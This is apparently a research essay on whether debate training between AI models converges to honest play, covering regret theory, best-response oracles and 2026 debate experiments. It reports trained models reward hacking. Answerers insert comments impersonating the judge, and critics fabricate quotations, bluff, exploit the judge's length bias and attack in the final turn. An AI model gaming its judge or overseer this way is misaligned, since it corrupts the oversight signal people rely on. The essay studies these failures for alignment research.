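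In the theory, such knowledge shortens the list of possible judges. Removing verifiers from a class never increases its debate learning dimension, and a class with one verifier has dimension zero. If debaters in the 41-judge example know that the favourite argument, if any, is one of a particular four, they need only two debates to find it and make at most one mistake. The large mistake counts in the examples therefore don't apply to debaters with a good model of the judge. In those examples, the debaters know almost nothing about the judge in advance, and they often learn nothing from verdicts on one question about which arguments will work on the next.

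The environment can choose the worst possible questions, which is also hard to reconcile with the authors' view that AI systems succeed by learning which cases nature produces. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) shows how much this freedom can matter in ordinary online learning. For one class of functions on $n$-bit inputs, an unrestricted adversary can force $2^n/2$ mistakes, but if the adversary is a program of size at most $s$, a learner can limit the mistakes to the order of $s\log s$. With $n=100$ and $s$ equal to a million, these numbers are about $6\times10^{29}$ and 20 million, ignoring constants. In *Online Classification with Predictions* (2024), a learner receives forecasts of future inputs. Accurate forecasts can greatly reduce its regret, and bad ones never make it worse than the worst-case bound. Both results concern learners that see the correct labels, so they don't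 carry over directly to debate.

Debaters remain sensitive to wrong verdicts unless they can also predict the errors. Suppose their list contains an ideal judge that defines the correct answers, and the real judge disagrees with it in 1 percent of 10,000 debates. Then $k=100$, and with $d=10$ the worst case is again on the order of 1,000 mistakes. Debaters who can predict the real judge's errors can discount those verdicts if they want the correct answer, or exploit the errors if they want to win.

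Even debaters with good prior knowledge of the judge may know more about its biases than about what helps it reach correct verdicts. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained quickly exploited the judge's preference for length. When they used the correct labels to train a model to write critiques that would convince the judge, the model learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard to change.

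The inequality $M\le L_A+(L_C-U)$ holds in every run with a reliable verifier, whatever the debaters know in advance. A trainer can count $L_A$ and $L_C$ from the verdicts, but $U$ depends on whether any reply could have defeated the answerer's argument. Even with a perfect model of the judge, the trainer would have to search over all the replies the critic could have made to find $U$.

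## Can best-response search replace the structural assumptions?

Finding the critic's best reply is a search problem, and one line of theory assumes access to a procedure that solves it, called an optimization oracle or best-response oracle. The oracle takes everything the opponent has played so far and returns the message that would have done best against it. The theory then counts calls to the oracle and needs no value functions, coverage or features.

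### Noisy best responses

Chen and colleagues apply this idea to debate, which they treat as a matrix game with $N$ possible messages on each side. Their pure oracle returns

$$\arg\max_{m}\sum_{s=1}^{t}u(m,c_s),$$

where $c_1,\dots,c_t$ are the opponent's past messages and $u(m,c)$ is the reward for playing $m$ against $c$.

Playing the oracle's answer every round is a bad strategy because it is predictable. The critic in the earlier example can specialise in statistics or law, but not both. If it always picks the speciality that would have done best so far, an answerer who can predict its choice hides each flaw in the other field and wins 80 percent of debates. The same answerer would have won 45 percent against a critic that kept either speciality throughout.

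The remedy is noise. A smooth oracle adds a random bonus to each message's total before picking the largest. The algorithm that uses it, follow-the-perturbed-leader, works as follows over $T$ rounds:

1. The player draws a random bonus for every possible message from an exponential distribution with mean $\sqrt{T/\ln N}$.
2. It plays the message with the highest sum of bonus and past winnings, counting what the message would have won against everything the opponent has played. This takes one call to the smooth oracle.
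3. It sees the opponent's move, updates the totals and repeats.

If the bonuses never changed, an opponent who reacts to the player's moves could work out what they are, so in a real game the player should draw new ones each round.

The algorithm's external regret, which is the ordinary comparison with the best single message in hindsight, is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. In a zero-sum game this is enough for equilibrium. If $R_A$ and $R_C$ are the two players' external regrets, and $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\nu$ are their average play over all rounds, then

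$$\mathrm{Expl}(\bar\mu,\bar\nu)=\frac{R_A+R_C}{T}.$$

Best-response search is appealing because the number of calls it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible messages, $N$. For messages of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\ln N$ is about 1,082. An average regret of 0.05, which gives an exploitability of 0.10, therefore takes about $1{,}082/0.05^2\approx430{,}000$ calls per player, ignoring constants. The bound for learners that treat every situation separately was about $10^{62}$ debates.

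This count assumes that both debaters write at the same time. If the critic reads the argument first, it chooses among complete plans, each of which specifies a reply to every argument. With $10^{30}$ plausible messages on each side, the logarithm of the number of plans is about $7\times10^{31}$, and the bound is useless again. One could instead count settings of the network's weights. Three million trainable 16-bit parameters give $\ln N\approx33$ million and about 13 billion calls, while 100 parameters bring the number of calls back down to about 440,000.

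### What a perfect best response cannot do

The noise is essential, because a best-response oracle alone is much weaker than it looks. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, give the learner a perfect best-response oracle and a second oracle that returns the payoff of any pair of moves. Each call to either oracle takes one unit of time. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below ½ in total time less than $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors. In zero-sum games, an algorithm needs the same amount of time just to get the average payoff reliably within ¼ of its equilibrium value. They also give an algorithm that reaches exploitability of order $\epsilon$ in time of about $\sqrt N/\epsilon^2$, so the bound is essentially tight. Without the best-response oracle, the time is proportional to $N$.

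The original theorem is about running time. Later papers describe it in different ways, and Chen and colleagues call it a lower bound of order $\sqrt N$ on regret. That can't be literally right, because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret over $T$ rounds can't exceed $T$. A learner with unlimited computing time can also keep its regret to about $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

For $10^{30}$ plausible messages, $\sqrt N$ is $10^{15}$ steps, and for all strings of 100 tokens it is about $10^{235}$. The hard game in the proof comes from a problem in local search, where the searcher can ask only for a better point near the current one. Hazan and Koren build a game in which each best response is equivalent to one such step. Their algorithm samples about $\sqrt N$ strategies at random, which probably include one of the top $\sqrt N$, and then follows best responses from there. A debate structured like the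 hard game would contain an enormous chain of arguments, where the best answer to each argument reveals only the next one. Real debates may contain no such chains, but ruling them out is a structural assumption.

The lower bound also shows how strong an assumption the smooth oracle is. Follow-the-perturbed-leader needs only about $\ln N/\epsilon^2$ smooth calls, so an efficient general way to build a smooth oracle from a pure one would contradict the $\sqrt N$ lower bound and therefore can't exist. The smooth oracle has to maximise winnings plus an independent random number for each message, and knowing one message's number doesn't help predict another's.

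In a debate, the bonuses would also make the algorithm play gibberish for thousands of rounds. With the numbers above, the average bonus is 20, but the largest of $10^{470}$ bonuses is about 21,600, while the largest among the $10^{30}$ plausible messages is only about 1,400. Suppose plausible messages win 65 percent of the time and gibberish never wins. The algorithm then plays gibberish for roughly the first 31,000 rounds, until the wins that a plausible message would have accumulated make up the difference in bonuses. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows about 21,600 lost wins in total.

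### Starting from a language model instead

A pretrained model offers a way out of this. If the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, which Chen and colleagues use in their main algorithm, the probability of playing $m$ after $t$ rounds is proportional to $e^{\eta t\bar u_t(m)}$. Here $\bar u_t(m)$ is the average reward of $m$ against the opponent's past play, and $\eta$ is a step size. Weighting each message by its probability under the reference model gives

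$$\pi_{t+1}(m)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)\,e^{\eta t\,\bar u_t(m)}.$$

This is the best KL-penalised policy from the discussion of coverage, with $\beta=1/(\eta t)$. An oracle call is therefore a standard KL-penalised training run against a random mixture of past opponents, with a penalty that weakens each round.

A standard calculation then replaces $\ln N$ in the regret bound with $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference model's probability of producing the behaviour to be learned. If a critic always faces the flawed argument (F) and its reference model produces the specific refutation (S) once in 10,000 attempts, $\ln(1/p)$ is only 9.2. With $\eta=0.05$, reaching an average regret of 0.05 takes about 3,700 rounds. The penalty falls to $\beta=0.1$ after 200 rounds and to $\beta=0.05$ after 400. A training run that holds $\beta$ at 0.1 therefore gets no further than the 200-round stage,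 when this critic still uses S too rarely to deter flawed arguments.

### Fine-tuning as an oracle

The number of calls is now reasonable, and the difficulty has moved to the work inside each call, which the theory counts as one unit. If S is 10,000 times rarer, appearing once in 100 million attempts, the number of rounds only doubles, to about 7,400. But in the worst case, the number of drafts needed to produce S is proportional to its rarity, so each call takes 10,000 times as much work.

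The rounds also have to run in order, because each best response depends on the moves before it. If each best-response call is a fine-tuning run that takes an hour, 430,000 rounds take 49 years, however many processors are available. The 3,700 rounds of the reference-model version take about five months, which is conceivable. The theory also assumes an oracle that can look up win rates, but the learner has to estimate them. Estimating one win rate to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes about 740 verdicts.

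Fine-tuning is also an approximate search, but small errors do little harm. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) allows best responses that fall short of the optimum by up to $\epsilon$. If one player learns with low regret and the other plays such a response each round, the shortfall adds at most $\epsilon$ to exploitability.

However, the optimum here is the best of all possible messages, while gradient descent searches locally and can stop at a reply that is only better than similar ones. A critic whose fine-tuning never samples S answers F with the general rebuttal (G), which is 0.70 below the best response. The algorithm then converges to (F, G), as it would if the critic were unable to produce S.

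The published experiments don't test fine-tuning as an oracle. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for both debaters and the judge, without training any of them. The debaters debated 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with long passages. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the passage. Debates lasted up to five rounds, and after each round the judge stated the probability that each side was right.

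To imitate a smooth oracle, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the probabilities shown to each debater, had the debaters sample tokens at a temperature of 0.8 instead of always choosing the most likely one, or did both. All three variants led to more correct verdicts than the control, and the combination led to the most, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.045. The judge also abstained less often.

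The evidence is weak. With 100 questions, that p-value corresponds to at most about 12 extra correct answers, and the result would not remain significant after correcting for testing three variants. The link to the theory is also loose. Sampling at a temperature is mathematically the same as adding Gumbel noise to the model's scores for each token, but follow-the-perturbed-leader adds noise to winnings accumulated over many games, and these debaters carried nothing over from one question to the next. The result suggests that varied arguments may help a judge, but it is little evidence of whether debaters can learn an equilibrium.

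### A small set of good strategies

Most possible messages are worthless, and a learner might exploit that. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, suppose that each player has an unknown set of $r$ good strategies. After rescaling, each strategy in the set earns at least 1 whatever the opponent does, and every other strategy earns at most some $\rho<1$. Their example is the set of all grammatically correct sentences.

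Their guarantee concerns swap regret, which is stricter than external regret. It asks how much a player would have gained by applying a fixed rule of the form "whenever I played $i$, play $\sigma(i)$ instead":

$$\max_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i}x_t(i)\,\big[u_t(\sigma(i))-u_t(i)\big],$$

where $x_t(i)$ is the probability of playing $i$ in round $t$ and $u_t(i)$ is its reward. External regret considers only rules that replace everything with the same strategy. The algorithm starts with a short list of strategies, adds best responses to it, and runs a standard swap-regret method on the list. Any best response belongs to the hidden set, because everything outside earns less. Buzaglo and colleagues claim a swap regret of order

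$$\sqrt{T\,r^3\log r},$$

which doesn't depend on $N$ at all, together with the usual external regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ whether or not a hidden set exists.

The proof appears to have a gap, because the algorithm adds strategies only in the first $\log T$ rounds (about 14 in a game of a million rounds) and the argument doesn't cover the rounds after that. Suppose the hidden set contains $a$ and $b$, the list starts with $a$, and $a$ is better against everything the opponent plays in those early rounds. If the opponent then switches to something that $b$ handles better, the simpler of the paper's two algorithms never adds $b$ and loses the difference between their payoffs in every remaining round. The fuller algorithm also runs follow-the-perturbed-leader on all strategies, so the gap doesn't affect its external-regret bound, but its swap-regret bound relies on the same argument. Adding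 strategies throughout the game might fix this.

Even if the bound is correct, it is useful only for very small hidden sets. The paper notes that it is meaningful for $r$ up to about $(T/\log T)^{1/3}$, which is about 42 for a million rounds. At $r=40$ the bound is 0.49 per round, and it falls to 0.05 only when $r$ is about 10. Ten strategies are just ten exact wordings, because each paraphrase counts as a separate strategy. With $10^{30}$ plausible messages, a bound of 0.05 would take about $3\times10^{94}$ rounds.

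Debate doesn't need the stricter guarantee of low swap regret. That guarantee leads to correlated equilibrium, which matters when the players' interests partly coincide, but in a zero-sum game low external regret is enough. The external bound is also usually smaller. For 100-token messages, $\ln N$ is 1,082, and $r^3\ln r$ exceeds that once $r$ reaches 9.

The assumption also fails to separate the honest argument (H) from F in the two-move debate. F wins 80 percent of debates against G, more than H wins against either reply, so a hidden set can't include H and exclude F. It must include both, and it can exclude only messages that always win less than 10 percent of debates, which is F's result against S. The critic's S does qualify as a hidden set of one, because it wins at least 35 percent of debates and G never wins more than 30. But this depends on one refutation working against every flaw.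 If a flaw can be in several places and each has its own refutation, the right refutation for one flaw is useless against the others, so no refutation is best against every argument.

A hidden set can thus distinguish sensible arguments from nonsense, but not honest arguments from persuasive ones. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be too restrictive in some domains, and suggest letting the good set depend on the opponent's action. Refutations have this dependence, since whether one is good depends on the argument it answers.

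### Growing a list of arguments

Assos and colleagues replace the hidden set with a condition on the pattern of payoffs. Each message from one player defines a function that labels the other player's messages as winning or losing. The game's dimension is the Littlestone dimension of this class of functions, which is the depth of the deepest tree that an adversary can use to force mistakes. If this dimension is finite, an equilibrium can be found with pure best responses, even when both players have infinitely many strategies.

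Their method is a variant of the double-oracle algorithm, a common way to solve large games. Each player keeps a finite list of strategies. The players take turns solving a version of the game in which the player whose turn it is can use any strategy, but the opponent can use only those on the opponent's own list. That player then adds its strategies from the solution to its list. The algorithm stops when neither player can change the value of the game by more than about $\epsilon$.

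For games with win-or-lose payoffs, the number of rounds is at most about $C^{L/\epsilon^2}$, where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension and $C$ is an unspecified constant. With $C=2$, $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Hazan and Koren's lower bound implies that some exponential dependence is unavoidable. Assos and colleagues point out that the algorithm often stops after far fewer rounds than the upper bound.

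A debate with simultaneous messages shows how soon the algorithm can stop. Suppose a flaw can be in any of $10^{30}$ places and each flaw has its own refutation. The eluder dimension is about $10^{30}$, but the Littlestone dimension is only 1 because the oracle supplies the matching refutation on request. By the earlier formula for simultaneous statements, an answerer who picks at random from a list of seven flaws wins at least 70 percent of its debates, which is within 10 percentage points of the highest possible rate. The algorithm can therefore stop after about seven additions. An honest argument wins only 65 percent of the time, so although best-response search works extremely well here, it leads the answerer to play dishonestly.

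### Average play and the final model

The regret guarantees apply to the average of everything the players did during training. Hazan and Koren's algorithm for games, for example, outputs the players' entire history of moves as a pair of mixed strategies. A training run normally ends with a single checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), which the theorems don't cover.

If the critic with two specialities alternates between statistics and law throughout training, its average play is the even mixture that makes honesty the answerer's best choice. But the last checkpoint specialises in one field, and an answerer who puts flaws in the other field beats it 80 percent of the time. When each is paired with an honest answerer, the average has an exploitability of zero and the last checkpoint has an exploitability of 0.15.

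The gap doesn't always arise. In the two-move debate, S is always the critic's better reply, so a low-regret critic of this kind settles on S, and the answerer then settles on H. The self-play algorithms with a KL penalty also have guarantees for their final policies, but only for the penalised game.

A trainer who wants the general guarantee has to keep every checkpoint and draw one at random for each debate. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 430,000 checkpoints, the checkpoints take about 7 petabytes for each player. Storing only a 3-million-parameter adapter for each checkpoint reduces that to under 3 terabytes, which is practical. The resulting mixture still includes the bad arguments from early in training, in proportion to how long the debaters used them. Training one network to imitate the mixture would avoid storing the checkpoints, but a single network may not have the capacity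 to do this.

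## What has self-play training shown in practice?

Kenton and colleagues published the strongest experimental evidence for debate training in August 2026. They tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The task was competition-style mathematics. Debate training did not use the correct answers, but the researchers had them, so they could measure how often the judge was wrong.

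### A critic that slows reward hacking

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both answerer and critic, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged. For comparison, the researchers trained the answerer in one run with the same judge but no critic, and in another with the reference answers in place of the judge.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
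| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45 percent of the gap between the first and last rows, but its effect after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the answerer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90 percent of its solutions when training was 30 percent complete, and in almost all of them by the time it was 60 percent complete. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This is valuable because a trainer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

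The difference in peak accuracy is small. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several solutions to one problem as independent. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the answerer's solutions, so slower training, rather than the critic, may explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

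The result also depends on limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which kept the critic from exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the trainer restricts the players. A word limit removes some of the critic's possible messages, including long, honest refutations as well as long bluffs, so any equilibrium that training reaches is an equilibrium of the restricted game.

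The researchers looked for cycles by pairing each debater with opponents saved slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The answerer improved against fixed critics for about the first 40 percent of the run, and the critic improved against fixed answerers for about the first 25 percent. After that, neither improved consistently and no clear cycle appeared. This is some evidence against the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies, but it doesn't show that the debaters reached an equilibrium. In the two-move debate, a critic that never tries the specific refutation (S) would also stop improving against an answerer that always plays the flawed argument (F). Every pairing of their late checkpoints would give the answerer 80 percent, while exploitability stayed at 0.70. Testing for exploitability requires training a new opponent against the final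 debaters, and the researchers report no such test.

The critic's reward levelled off early, but there are signs that it could have done better. When the researchers trained the same model with correct answers to say whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. So the model can learn more about which solutions are wrong than the critic used to win debates. The judge may have held the critic back, because it was hard to convince of the truth.

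Starting behaviour seemed to matter little. Answerers told to give wrong answers recovered to about the same peak accuracy. Whether critics were told to be honest or to attack, they ended up pointing out real gaps in solutions but also nitpicking the wording of problems. This suggests that the rewards determine what behaviour training produces. But a prompt is a mild intervention, and all the runs started from the same model, so they probably shared its blind spots.

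Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its chain of reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that the answerer had misread the problem. Letting the answerer reply to the critique restored nearly all the accuracy lost by weakening the judge. Answers can therefore be accurate even when the critic is dishonest, so anyone claiming "honest play" has to specify which debater they mean.

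One side experiment is relevant to low-dimensional structure. When trained on only a fifth of the problems, models that learned from reference answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The gap was smaller for models trained with the judge alone. The researchers suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one. If so, the judge's verdicts have a simple structure that a learner can pick up quickly, but much of that structure consists of the judge's mistakes.

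### Other attempts to train debaters

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B debaters on harder problems from the mathematics dataset MATH (*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*). With Llama 3.1 8B as a weak judge, the answerer's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, but less than with reference answers. With a stronger judge, the methods gave similar results because that judge was already almost always right.

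The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In debates where it spoke twice, it first agreed with the answerer and then attacked in the final turn, when the answerer could no longer reply. The weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the answerers kept improving. This is possible because the reward still favours correctness if the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, even if it accepts only 20 percent of correct solutions and 5 percent of wrong ones. The results come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic.

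Whether the critic needs training at all is disputed. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) imitates training without updating any weights:

1. The model writes 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A judge scores every pair.
3. Choosing the solution or critique with the best score out of $n$ samples stands in for training, and a larger $n$ for more training.

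With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, adding an ordinary critic helped on the programming and formal-proof questions, where the solutions the judge chose without a critic became less accurate as $n$ grew. Choosing the best of ten critiques added no measurable accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that debate with a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the two sides must train together.

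Both results could be right. Reinforcement learning may push an answerer far enough to find a fixed critic's weaknesses, while choosing among a few dozen solutions does not. The Arcadia Alignment experiment also covered only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit. It can test only critiques that the model already writes fairly often, because a refutation that appears once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.5 percent chance of being among 50 samples.

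*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained small models on the prover-estimator protocol, using questions about long stories. In this protocol, a prover model breaks a claim into parts, and an estimator model gives each part a probability of being true. Training hardly changed the prover, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. Larger models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, did not clearly learn either.

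Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives do not lead to equilibria that gradient descent can learn, and they regard the failure as structural, not a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They updated the prover once every five iterations, so the main run of up to 100 iterations contained at most 20 updates. The rewards were noisy, and the prover often produced parts unrelated to the original claim. The experiment shows that this protocol is hard to get working with small models, but it provides little evidence about what successful training would produce.

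Earlier training experiments tested whether better debaters help the judge. Anthropic's Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update described self-play training that had not significantly improved judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear improvement. Each debater defended an assigned answer about a story that the judge could not see. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, an account of this work published by FAR.AI, the stories were 5,000 to 8,000 words long and the debaters could show the judge certified quotations. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but not when a stronger model argued alone. The researchers measured skill by win rates against other checkpoints, so the debaters' exploitability is again unknown.

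None of the 2026 studies measured how often the starting model already produced the critiques that later won, so they can't show whether training found rare refutations. The tactics that clearly spread were emotive language, fabricated quotations and a late change of position, all of which a model could easily produce by chance. The studies also provide little evidence about the effect of debater size. Kenton, Wells and their colleagues varied the strength of the judge but not that of the debaters, and Guan and Hou compared debaters of different sizes that all failed to learn.

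### What win rates and judge accuracy leave out

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines the two usual measures in the standard way. A debater's win rate is the share of debates the judge awards it against a given opponent, averaged over both sides of each question. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the correct answer when two copies of the same debater argue for opposite answers.

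Neither win rate nor judge accuracy measures distance from equilibrium. Two copies of a model that swap sides each win 50 percent of their debates, even if a third model could easily beat them. Judge accuracy can fall as debaters approach equilibrium. In the two-move debate, suppose the answerer is honest (H) and the critic uses the general rebuttal (G). The judge accepts the honest argument 70 percent of the time, and exploitability is 0.15. If the critic switches to S, the debaters reach equilibrium and exploitability falls to zero, but the judge accepts the honest argument only 65 percent of the time.

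Judge accuracy still matters, because debate is of little use if the judge remains wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), untrained copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent after it. Hearing a single advocate did not help them. Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, but the drop was not statistically significant.

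The human judges' improvement is encouraging, but their final accuracy is not high. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, and for a group that size, 57.6 percent is within sampling error of the 50 percent expected from guessing. Debate may have corrected misconceptions without making these judges reliable.

The critic's knowledge seems to matter as well, because a critic that knows no more than the judge can't offer a refutation, whatever equilibrium it reaches. In their experiments without training, Elasky and colleagues found that debate raised the judge's balanced accuracy score by 7 to 16 percentage points in the three pairings where it helped. It helped only if the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and if the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In later work, they also found that debate didn't help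 judges below a minimum level of ability.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also provides some direct evidence on whether honest argument has an advantage. The researchers asked four language models about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating and rewording each question, and kept the 145 on which every model's answers stayed consistent. The models then debated these questions with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, and were more persuasive when defending the position they had given as their own.

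This fits the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions had no correct answers, so the study concerns sincerity rather than truth. In side-by-side comparisons, a different model rated arguments against the debater's own view higher, especially in clarity and relevance. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one they expected the judge to like. They had no training in debate, so the advantage of sincerity might disappear once reinforcement learning rewards persuasive arguments for either side.

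### The argument from board games

Supporters of debate can reply that self-play works very well in games where nobody verified realizability, completeness or coverage beforehand. OpenAI compared debate training to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself, and to its own work on the video game Dota 2 when it announced the debate proposal in 2018. Self-play has also produced expert-level programs for poker and Stratego, and strong Diplomacy programs have combined it with records of human games.

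This is a fair objection to treating the assumptions as necessary, because the theorems show that training succeeds if the assumptions hold, not that it fails if they don't. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that the poker programs DeepStack and Libratus have theoretical guarantees of convergence, so their success partly supports the theory. Diplomacy is stronger evidence for the objection because it has seven players, and the guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't cover it.

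Go also shows that a program can be very strong and still far from equilibrium. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They kept KataGo frozen and trained a new program solely to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its moves, but had no access to the weights.

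The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then patched KataGo to pass only when passing could no longer change the result, and trained a new attacker against it. The new attacker got KataGo to lose large rings of stones. It won all 1,048 of its games against the patched program without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than the best human players. Even when the original KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72 percent of games.

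These attackers play Go badly and lose to amateurs. Their success comes from one specific weakness, which human experts have also learned to exploit. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Wang and colleagues' best attacker won over 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search. If that rate holds on average over both colours, a pair of KataGo copies has exploitability of at least

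$$0.97-0.03=0.94,$$

where the maximum is 1. For the ten-million-position version, the same calculation gives 0.44.

A strong player can still be highly exploitable. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to a single clever line has the same exploitability as one that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how hard the weakness is to find. By that measure KataGo is still much better than a beginner, though the second attack needed less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. This may be good enough for ordinary play, but it is less reassuring when debate has to supervise a capable model that might look for weaknesses.

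Debate also has a much worse outcome signal than Go. A computer can always determine the correct winner from a finished Go board, with very little computation. A debate needs a judge, whose verdict can change when the same transcript is judged again. Wells and colleagues estimate that a run of 100 steps with 512 debates each costs about $250 using language models, or half a cent per debate. If people judged those 51,200 debates at ten minutes each and $30 an hour, the verdicts alone would cost about $256,000.

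The more basic difference is that the purpose of playing Go is to win, whereas winning a debate is only evidence of a good argument. KataGo's designers wanted it to win more games, and self-play rewarded that. A critic that wins more debates by inventing quotations has become better at the debate game but less useful.

### Estimating exploitability for two debaters

The method used against Go programs carries over to debate. A trainer freezes one debater and uses reinforcement learning to search for a best response to it. Timbers and colleagues call the result an approximate best response. For a trained answerer $\mu$ and critic $\nu$, the procedure would be:

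1. Freeze both debaters, the judge and the rules, including any word limit.
2. Train several new answerers $\mu_i'$ against $\nu$ and several new critics $\nu_j'$ against $\mu$, using different random seeds, starting models and training methods.
3. Choose the most successful challenger on each side with one set of questions.
4. Measure the win rates of the chosen challengers on new questions.

The estimate is

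$$\widehat{\mathrm{Expl}}=V(\mu_{\text{best}}',\nu)-V(\mu,\nu_{\text{best}}'),$$

where both values are the answerer's win rates. Apart from sampling error, it can't exceed the true exploitability, because no challenger does better than a best response. With 770 independent debates for each win rate, the estimate is accurate to within 0.05 of these challengers' true gain, with 95 percent confidence.

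The fourth step has to use new questions because picking the best of many challengers favors those that got lucky. If 20 challengers all have a true win rate of 50 percent and each plays 100 debates, the best of them will appear to win about 59 percent.

A large estimate shows that the debaters are far from equilibrium, but not why. A new critic might win because it finds real errors or because it deceives the judge. Telling these apart requires questions with known answers or careful reading of the transcripts. The estimate also depends on the rules. A challenger held to a word limit can't reveal the verbosity exploit that Kenton and colleagues found when there was no limit.

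Cost doesn't explain why the tests are missing, at least for small models. Training ten new answerers and ten new critics would cost about $5,000 at Wells and colleagues' prices if each needed a full run. The Arcadia Alignment method, which needs no training, estimates how much a critic could gain by choosing better critiques from the gap between an average critique and the best of 50. This costs around $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 if the debates include rebuttals.

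A small estimate is much harder to interpret, because a good search can miss even simple weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on very bad poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. Against a player who always calls, their method found only 69 percent of the possible gain, while an older method based on poker heuristics found 99 percent. Against a player who chooses at random, their method found 99 percent and the older one 65 percent. Either method alone would have underestimated one player's exploitability by about a third.

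Head-to-head results can mislead even more. In Leduc poker, a small game with an exact solution, a reinforcement-learning agent lost an average of 0.72 chips per game to a near-equilibrium opponent. But best responses could gain a total of 4.78 against it, slightly more than against a player who chose at random.

Language makes it harder to find a refutation that would defeat the answerer. If the challenger's starting model writes such a refutation once in 10,000 attempts, a run with 51,200 debates would contain it about five times. If the model writes it once in a million attempts, 95 percent of such runs would never contain it. Challengers that start from the same model as the debaters also miss the same arguments, including any the model deliberately avoids.

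How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. If $p$ is the probability beforehand that a serious exploit exists, and $q$ is the probability that the search finds one that does, the probability that one exists after the search has failed is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.9$, this is 9 percent. With $q=0.01$, it is 49.7 percent, so the search has told the trainer almost nothing.

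A trainer can estimate $q$ by planting weaknesses, for example by fine-tuning copies of the critic to overlook a particular kind of error, and counting how often new answerers learn to exploit them. This would at least reveal a search too weak to find anything. But Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to remove the easy exploits, so planted weaknesses may be easier to find than the ones left over from training. KataGo was still vulnerable to the ring attack after training that took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor.

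## What follows for the claim that debate training converges to honest play?

A failed assumption leaves the question of convergence open, and the lower bounds don't settle it. In the hard case behind Foster and colleagues' bound, a failed message gives no information about which message would succeed, whereas flaws in arguments may resemble one another. Suppose a critic finds sign errors in short derivations once in 20 attempts but in long ones only once in 10,000. Training on short derivations could teach it to check signs everywhere and so catch errors in long derivations that it almost always missed before, but no theorem guarantees or rules out this transfer.

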